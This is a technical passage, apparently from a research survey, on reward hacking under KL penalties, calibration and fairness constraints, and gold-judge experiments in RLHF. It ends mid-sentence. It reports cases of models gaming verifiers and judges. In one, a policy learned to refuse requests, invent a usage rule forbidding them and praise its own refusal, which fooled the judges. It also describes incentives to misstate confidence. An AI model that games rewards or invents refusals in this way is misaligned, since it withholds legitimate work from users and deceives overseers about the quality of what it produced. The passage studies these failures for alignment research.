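The example gave gaming a 5% head start. One might hope that a KL penalty does more against a trick the reference model almost never produces. For the cheapest change that moves an event's probability from q to p, the divergence is

KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, less than half of the 0.19 nats that picking the better of two samples can add. The event becomes 10,000 times as likely, but only the logarithm of that factor, about 9.2, enters the KL divergence, and it is multiplied by the 1% of outputs in which the event occurs. Even if the event had started at one in a billion, raising it to 1% would add only 0.15 nats.

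The score advantage a trick needs to become common therefore grows only logarithmically with its rarity. At β = 0.2, a trick that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's outputs and scores 1.84 points above everything else appears in 1% of the optimal policy's outputs. With a 3-point advantage, it appears in 77% of them. A reward that is always 0 or 1 can't produce gaps this large, but an unbounded reward model can, so its highest scores matter a great deal.

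### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a formal version of the idea that rare acts add little to a KL penalty. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Their result depends on how quickly the probability of an extreme value falls off. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws such as 1/t³ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

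If the proxy reward of the reference model's outputs is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. These outputs all score more than t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), where U is the proxy reward of the reference model's outputs. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

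If c = 10 and the tail is 1/t³, a policy with a threshold of 1,000 produces an extreme output 1% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it produces one extreme output in 100,000, its average reward is at least as high, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

As a policy's KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero, so does the most it can raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies with a small KL divergence have a very high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the result to language models that write token by token, provided the reward depends only on the finished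 text.

The theorem requires a reward with no upper limit. With a verifier that pays 0 or 1, doing anything 1% more often adds at most 0.01 to the average reward. Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but a cap can misstate the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, it would make a stock-trading agent disregard huge gains and losses. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. The closed form cannot predict the outcome here, because with a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no optimum.

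They also prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The closed form suggests why, since exp((V + X)/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, training therefore shifts the distribution of X but leaves V distributed as if training had used the true reward alone.

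To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences whose Starling scores would be too high. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

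That is reassuring about these two models, but it covers only half of the positive theorem's conditions. The tests measured the total reward, not the error separately, and did not check independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In their counterexample, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where a large normal error is added. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then come from that range, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward to a limit of 1 instead of raising it indefinitely. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1.) They suspect that such dependence explains why true quality fell under heavy optimization in earlier RLHF experiments.

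Other work on Goodhart's law reaches similar conclusions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing the measure is merely useless or actively harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. It models optimization as selecting outputs that score above a rising threshold on the measure, with no KL penalty.

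If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though the proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking the outputs that remain. In the other example, large heavy-tailed errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example. So a tail test alone can't certify a reward model, and the designer also needs to know whether the outputs it overrates tend to be bad.

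### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a correlation r between proxy and true reward, measured over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and make no assumption about tails or independence. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as humans do. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behavior had no effect on the correlation.

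Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be a policy's improvements over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) · (Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² = E_π[μ_π/μ_base − 1]

Here the occupancy measure μ_π is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. The bound follows from writing the proxy as the sum of a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so any larger improvement in the proxy has to come from the true reward.

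The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm. That reverses the prices of rare and common acts:

| Change in an event's probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.83 | 4.3 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that made the first change would need to improve the proxy by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

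The earlier example with equal rewards meets the theorem's conditions. Correct answers earn a true reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, which gives a correlation of 0.87 under the reference model. The bound guarantees that the KL-penalized optimum raises the true reward by at least 39 percentage points, and the actual gain is 58, from 20% to 78%. This policy isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, yet its gaming rate rises from 5% to 19.6%.

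Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the guarantee is weak against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They solve for that worst case exactly and train the policy to do as well as possible under it. The resulting bound is

Δ_true ≥ r · Δ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Δ_proxy²)

The correction subtracts the part of the divergence that the proxy's own improvement accounts for. In the example above, this leaves nothing, and the bound equals the true gain of 58 points. In experiments across five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues'.

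Neither bound applies to a policy that reaches states the base policy never visits. As Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation doesn't restrict the true reward in those states, so it could be arbitrarily low. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, which technically satisfies the condition, but if the policy favors text the base model would almost never write, χ² becomes so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful. The designer also has to estimate r, which requires some access to the true reward.

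Laidlaw and colleagues also propose measuring divergence over the states the two policies visit, whereas the usual penalty compares their choices at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a true improvement in general, because small differences in actions can compound and lead to very different states.

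Their results for the glucose task fit this account. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty strength, in thousands.

| Training on the glucose task | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
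| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

In these experiments, whether a penalty compares states or actions matters far more than which divergence it uses. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states beat a χ² penalty on states. For a chatbot that answers once, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, so only the divergence can make a difference. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test, χ² reached a true reward of 16.94 and KL reached 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. This is weak evidence for replacing KL in chatbots. The case for penalizing states is stronger for agents that act over many steps.

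### When the reference model is itself an imitator

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer is content with behavior close to the reference model's. In practice, the reference model is a network trained to predict human text, and people may trust the humans more than the network's predictions of them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the predictor without being close to the humans it predicts.

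Suppose the trusted humans never perform some harmful act, and the predictor, having seen only finite data, gives it a probability of one in a million. This prediction is nearly perfect. A policy that performs the act 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the predictor, but its divergence from the humans is infinite. Even a policy identical to the predictor has infinite divergence from the humans. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the humans and the policy can both have a small divergence from the predictor without this limiting the policy's divergence from the humans.

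The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that has predicted the humans well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts reward-maximizing behavior. The two fit all past data equally well. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, and each extra bit at most halves its weight.

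An agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then act as the twin predicts. A twin whose description is 20 bits longer keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, so switching to its behavior adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent goes on acting. The extra description could be much longer than 20 bits, but its length doesn't depend on how good the humans' behavior was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the KL divergence more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

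The argument assumes that new situations keep arising, that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, and that the agent is capable enough to find policies that earn such reward. Its least realistic assumption is an ideal predictor, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues concede this but argue that a flaw in the predictor's careful reasoning should worry anyone building approximations to it.

They also looked for the mechanism in a real model, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. The teacher had a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of total KL over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to give empty replies, and the student gave empty replies back, each of which earned a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, it did so less consistently. The teacher used most of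 the limit in the first few replies, after which the predictor also assigned high probability to further empty replies.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring a student's remarks in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from real human text than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of transcript comparisons. The experiment shows that a policy can switch to simple, un-humanlike behavior with only a small KL divergence, but the agent was far too weak to test the theorem's more alarming predictions.

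It also shows why an average KL per token can mislead. One early switch can change everything that follows, so lengthening a conversation while keeping the same total KL budget lowers the average without reducing the silence. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total.

A different divergence would solve only part of the problem. If a policy always does what the predictor does one time in a million, its KL divergence from the predictor is about 14 nats, but its χ² divergence is about a million. A χ² penalty would therefore discourage this behavior far more strongly, but it wouldn't remove the probability that the predictor already gives to acts the humans would never perform. Limits on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, do worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the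 imperfect reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is the trusted one.

The proposal changes the reference model and keeps the KL limit. The new reference model, a pessimistic imitator, keeps every hypothesis about the humans that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the humans is among these hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the humans, and gives zero probability to any act that the humans would never perform.

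Nobody has tested the proposal, because computing this imitator exactly is intractable and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the ensemble might leave out the hypothesis that matters. Even a faithful version would sometimes stop and wait for a human, though less often over time. Staying close to human behavior could also keep it from fully using abilities that humans lack.

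## What has been proved about parity, calibration and other averages

Unlike a KL penalty, a parity or calibration constraint applies to one rate, so the designer has to decide which cases to average over. Research on algorithmic fairness has worked out much of what such a constraint still permits once those cases are chosen. Most of its examples involve loan applicants or people awaiting trial, but the same algebra applies to prompts.

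### Equal on every attribute, unequal on every combination

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split. A classifier accepts only black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

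The classifier satisfies parity for race and for gender because it accepts 50% of each racial group and 50% of each gender. But within each of the four combinations of race and gender, it accepts either everyone or no one. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Comparing error rates instead doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. If half the people in each combination are qualified, the false positive rates also match across race and across gender.

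In this example, parity at 50% lets the classifier accept any share t of black men, from 0 to 1, as long as it accepts the same share of white women and a share 1 − t of each of the other two groups. The number of free rates grows quickly with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, but a fixed overall rate plus parity on each attribute gives only 11 equations. A limit on average harm, which some RLHF methods impose, is a single constraint.

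Nobody can demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a large but structured family of subgroups, such as all combinations of attribute values. If a subgroup makes up a share α of the population and its acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by β, they require

α · β ≤ γ

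In the example, each intersection has α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so the violation αβ is 0.125. Multiplying by α relaxes the constraint for groups too small to measure, but it also leaves them unprotected. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a group with 2% of the population can be off by 50 percentage points, and a group with 1% can have any rate at all. The pooled cap described earlier has the same weakness.

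### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a classifier under so many constraints by setting up a game between two algorithms. In each round, the Auditor searches the family for the subgroup with the largest violation and attaches a penalty to it. The Learner then looks for a classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties. It counts the penalties from all earlier rounds and adds some random noise for stability.

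The Learner may never settle on one classifier. If the Auditor penalizes it for accepting too many black men, it may switch to accepting too few, and the Auditor will then penalize the opposite error. The algorithm therefore outputs a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. After a polynomial number of rounds, the mixture's error is within a chosen margin ν of the best that the constraints allow, and its violations exceed γ by at most a multiple of ν. This guarantee holds for the average over the mixture, not for each classifier in it.

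The proof assumes that both players can solve their search problems, but the Auditor's is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts a set of labels better than chance by at least a small margin whenever some rule in a given family does so by a larger margin. The problems are equivalent because membership in a mistreated group helps predict the classifier's decisions. In the example, neither race nor gender alone predicts the decision better than a coin toss, but the rule "accept black men, reject everyone else" predicts it correctly 75% of the time.

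Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for families as simple as combinations of attributes. But ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the Auditor in their experiments. If the Auditor finds a violation, it can be checked directly by measuring that group's rate, but if the Auditor finds none, it may have missed one.

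### The forecaster who always states the base rate

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) similarly observes that the long-run frequency of rain is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one.

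The Brier score separates the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

E[(q − a)²] = E[(q − p_q)²] − Var(p_q) + p̄(1 − p̄)

Here p_q is the accuracy among answers with stated confidence q, and p̄ is the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecaster. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the formula to Murphy in 1973. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives it in a few lines from the law of total variance.

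Now suppose that half of the questions are easy, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 30%.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% on easy, 30% on hard | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% on easy, 20% on hard | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A strict calibration constraint would allow the first forecaster and forbid the third, although the third is far more useful.

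Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repayment. The scores are calibrated for that community, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration on every set in a rich family of sets that may overlap. If the family includes the set of hard questions, the constant 60% forecast fails, because only 30% of those answers are correct.

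Their algorithm looks for a set whose members with the same prediction have an average outcome that differs from it by more than a tolerance α. It corrects those predictions and repeats until it finds no such set. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must end. They also prove that multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy, since for any chosen collection of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has squared error within 6α of the best one's. Parity has no such guarantee, because even the true probabilities can violate it. But multicalibration is no easier to compute, because finding the next set to correct is again equivalent to weak agnostic learning.

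### Scoring one answer at a time

The Brier score can also serve as a penalty on individual answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty for stating confidence q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest at q = p. A score that always favors the true probability is called strictly proper. The model now does best by stating the true probability for every answer, whatever it states elsewhere. In the example above, stating 60% instead of 90% on an easy question adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. A model that fully followed this incentive would be calibrated on every group it could recognize, without anyone having to list the groups.

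In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues add this penalty to an ordinary reward for correctness. An answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if not, minus the squared gap between that score and the model's stated confidence. They prove that a model gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the best answer is still the one most likely to be correct.

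The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it fails this test. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, receives a reward of 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with honest confidence, receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scores avoid this problem if the correctness reward is large enough.

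A proper score therefore makes calibrated confidence informative, but it can't correct for a faulty verifier. In training, p is the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. Suppose the model can give an honest answer with a 70% chance of passing or a gamed one that is sure to pass. Their average rewards are 0.7 and 1 with the correctness reward alone, and 0.49 and 1 with the Brier penalty, so the penalty increases the advantage of gaming from 0.3 to 0.51. The model would also state 100% confidence in the gamed answer, and this would count as perfect calibration because the verifier always accepts that answer.

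Training directly on a measured calibration error would be worse, because the measure is easy to game. Expected calibration error, the standard measure, groups forecasts by their stated value and compares each value with how often the outcome occurred in that group. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states a different number each time, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome and the measured error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always states 50% gets an error close to zero on a large sample. They prove that under all previously known calibration measures, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

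According to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), forecasters who make predictions in sequence can also lower their expected calibration error by basing predictions on past results. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes incentives to misstate later forecasts to cancel earlier errors, and to exaggerate uncertainty.

Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure under which honesty is optimal. It splits the forecasts at a threshold, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums and averages the result over all thresholds. But any sound measure of calibration must approach zero for every calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, including one who always states the base rate. For the easy and hard questions above, honest forecasts score better than a constant 60% by only 0.09/T on a random sample of T answers, which is 0.00009 for 1,000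 answers. Under the average Brier score, the advantage is 0.09 at any sample size.

### Averages that cannot all be equal

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that calibration and equal error rates usually cannot be imposed together. They consider scores that are calibrated within each of two groups, with the same average score for positive cases in both groups and the same average score for negative cases in both groups. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

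The proof is short. Let x be the average score of negative cases and y that of positive cases. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate b, so

(1 − b)x + by = b

Base rates of 50% and 20% give x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that satisfying the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

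Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If p is the base rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate)

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and the miss rate is the share of positive cases that go unflagged. She was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found more false positives among black defendants, and the tool's developer replied that its high-risk flags were equally precise for both races. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high.

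The same arithmetic limits a monitor for reward gaming. Suppose it checks 1,000 outputs on hard prompts, 500 of them gamed, and 1,000 on ordinary prompts, 100 of them gamed. Suppose it also catches 80% of the gamed outputs in each group.

| | Hard prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal precision: share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Honest outputs flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
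| Equal false positive rate: honest outputs flagged | 25 of 500 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 64% |

If training withholds the reward from every flagged output, equal precision makes honest work lose its reward nine times as often on hard prompts as on ordinary ones. That would discourage honest solutions to hard prompts, which are already rare. Equal false positive rates avoid this disparity, but then more than a third of the flags on ordinary prompts are wrong.

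Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova treat base rates as facts about the world. When a model states confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy, which training can change. A model trained to meet all of Kleinberg et al.'s conditions on easy and hard questions could do so by answering more easy questions wrongly until its accuracy was the same on both, and then stating that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

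### What finer constraints cost in data

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m² samples. For a 5% rate and a margin of one percentage point, that is

1.96² · 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A single pooled rate therefore takes few samples to measure, but measuring the rate separately in each of the 1,024 intersections of ten attributes takes about 1.9 million. For all 1,024 estimates to be within the margin at once with 95% confidence, each needs about 7,800 samples, or 8 million in total.

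Kearns and colleagues' method needs far less data because its measure multiplies each violation by the group's size. The amount needed grows with the number of attributes instead of the number of intersections. Among 1,825 random outputs, an intersection that makes up 1/1,024 of the population appears about twice, which is enough to establish that the group is small but far too few to estimate its rate reliably.

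*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines almost exactly how many samples multicalibration requires. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ samples, compared with ε⁻² for plain calibration, which a forecaster who knows the average can satisfy by always predicting it. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration, compared with 100 times for plain calibration. The ε⁻³ rate applies even when the number of groups grows very slowly as ε shrinks. With a fixed list of groups, the rate is ε⁻², though the constant factor may double with each group added.

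These figures are for calibrating averages. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that statistics involving two or three successive levels of estimation require on the order of ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁵ samples, respectively.

### Prompts do not come with groups

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that group fairness is intractable for general-purpose language models, because each combination of population, use and sensitive attribute has its own requirements and there are too many combinations to check. A chatbot's prompts also come without the list of attributes that a lender usually has for its applicants. Removing sensitive attributes from the text doesn't solve the problem, since language models can often infer a writer's age, location or gender from other clues.

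The negative results also apply to generated text. A model could game hard coding prompts and ordinary mathematics prompts, but not ordinary coding prompts or hard mathematics prompts. If all four kinds were equally common, its gaming rate would be the same for both difficulty levels and for both subjects. The incompatibility theorems hold for any scores, however a system produces them. The designer may need even more data than in lending, because Kearns and colleagues assume a fixed set of labeled cases, but in reinforcement learning the outputs change with the policy, so the designer has to collect and label new ones during training.

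The positive results apply only to groups that somebody has defined. They also depend on correct labels, so using even very fine groups doesn't help find gaming that the detector misses.

Calibration for language models also needs to hold within groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model could be calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, because the errors cancel out. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies multicalibration to the individual claims in a long answer.

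Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such errors within a single topic. They had already calibrated a predictor by topic. On computer-security questions where it gave answers a 70–80% chance of being correct, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the predictor's average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

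Their method can build topic groups by clustering embeddings, which are numerical representations of the prompts. It forms further groups from a language model's answers to questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. They prove that extra groups can improve accuracy only if they provide information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups don't.

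Fedorova and colleagues adjust the predictor after training and never use its scores as a reward, so the model has no incentive to change its reasoning. A training constraint on the same groups would create that incentive, because the model could change which group a response falls into by no longer writing down the alternatives it considers. Groups based on the prompt alone are safer for training, since the model can't change which prompt it receives. But grouping by prompt would not have revealed the errors in the computer-security example, where the difference was in how the model had reasoned.

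## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

The closed form and the tail theorems describe policies that training may never reach. To see what a KL penalty does in a real run, an experimenter has to vary its weight β and measure the true reward at each value. In RLHF the true reward is human judgment, which is noisy and expensive to collect.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgments by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. The design is still in use, for example by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first fine-tune a language model on example responses. They then use the gold model to compare pairs of the language model's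 outputs, and train a proxy reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they train the policy on the proxy's scores alone and score the result with the gold model. In a run that ends in gaming, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score peaks and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model had about the same gold score, whatever the penalty coefficient β was. A larger β only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. Either method can prevent the gold score from declining after its peak, but the designer has to know roughly where the peak is, and finding it takes some access to the true reward.

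In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models as judges. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its ratings and used them as the reward for GRPO. When these judges rated answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from them, while the gold judge's ratings collapsed. Training against a larger Qwen3 judge raised the peak gold rating and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it.

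For the KL sweep, they used the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, to train Llama-3.1-8B with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's ratings showed similar gaming at every value of β.

The closed-form optimum suggests why. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations of the group's scores. At β = 0.1, if one output scores a standard deviation above another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even the strongest penalty in the sweep therefore leaves room for very large changes, given enough training. The sweep is good evidence that weak penalties don't stop the gaming, but it doesn't show whether a much stronger one would have stopped it while still letting the model learn.

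The study also revealed a weakness in the gold-model design. When the training judge reasoned before rating, the gold ratings became very high. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped. But they show that a policy can game a gold judge it was never trained against, which makes a rising gold score weaker evidence of improvement.

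*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to earn points under systems of rules that contained loopholes. In this setting too, a KL penalty changed the search for loopholes only marginally, as did two other forms of regularization.

### A test small enough to compute exactly

Li and colleagues used a task small enough that they needed no judge. The 64 prompts are the products a × b with both numbers between 2 and 9, and the model answers with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, so they could compute the probability of every answer to every prompt at each step they recorded.

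For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. The experiment varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The verifier makes the same number of errors either way, so counting errors in an audit would not reveal the difference.

The starting model's supervised training data included a few of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The model then trained on the verifier's reward for 400 steps without a KL penalty, in ten runs per condition. The gaming fractions below are averages of the per-prompt fractions.

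| | Gaming fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After training, each wrong answer accepted on 1 prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After training, one wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 0.160 | 0.840 |

The last gaming fraction is noisy, with its ten runs ranging from 0.02 to 0.56. Their median, 0.11, is below the starting value. The evidence that training can amplify a shared wrong answer comes from other settings. Gaming rose in all ten runs when the learning rate was tripled, by 0.60 on average, and it rose by 0.66 with sampled GRPO in groups of eight.

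At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers accepted on only one prompt became more common, so whether gaming rises or falls depends partly on the learning rate. But at every learning rate where training was stable, gaming was more common at the end of training when more prompts shared the wrong answer.

### How prompts influence one another

The closed form treats each prompt separately and predicts no change in any prompt's gaming fraction. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can change its answers to the others.

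Take a model that passes 47% of the time, roughly the starting rate here, and gives the wrong answer 17 equally often on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts 17, the answer earns 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 more than average, and training makes it more likely. Where the verifier rejects 17, it earns 0.47 less than average, and training makes it less likely. If all 64 prompts accept it, every push is upward. If only one does, the average push is

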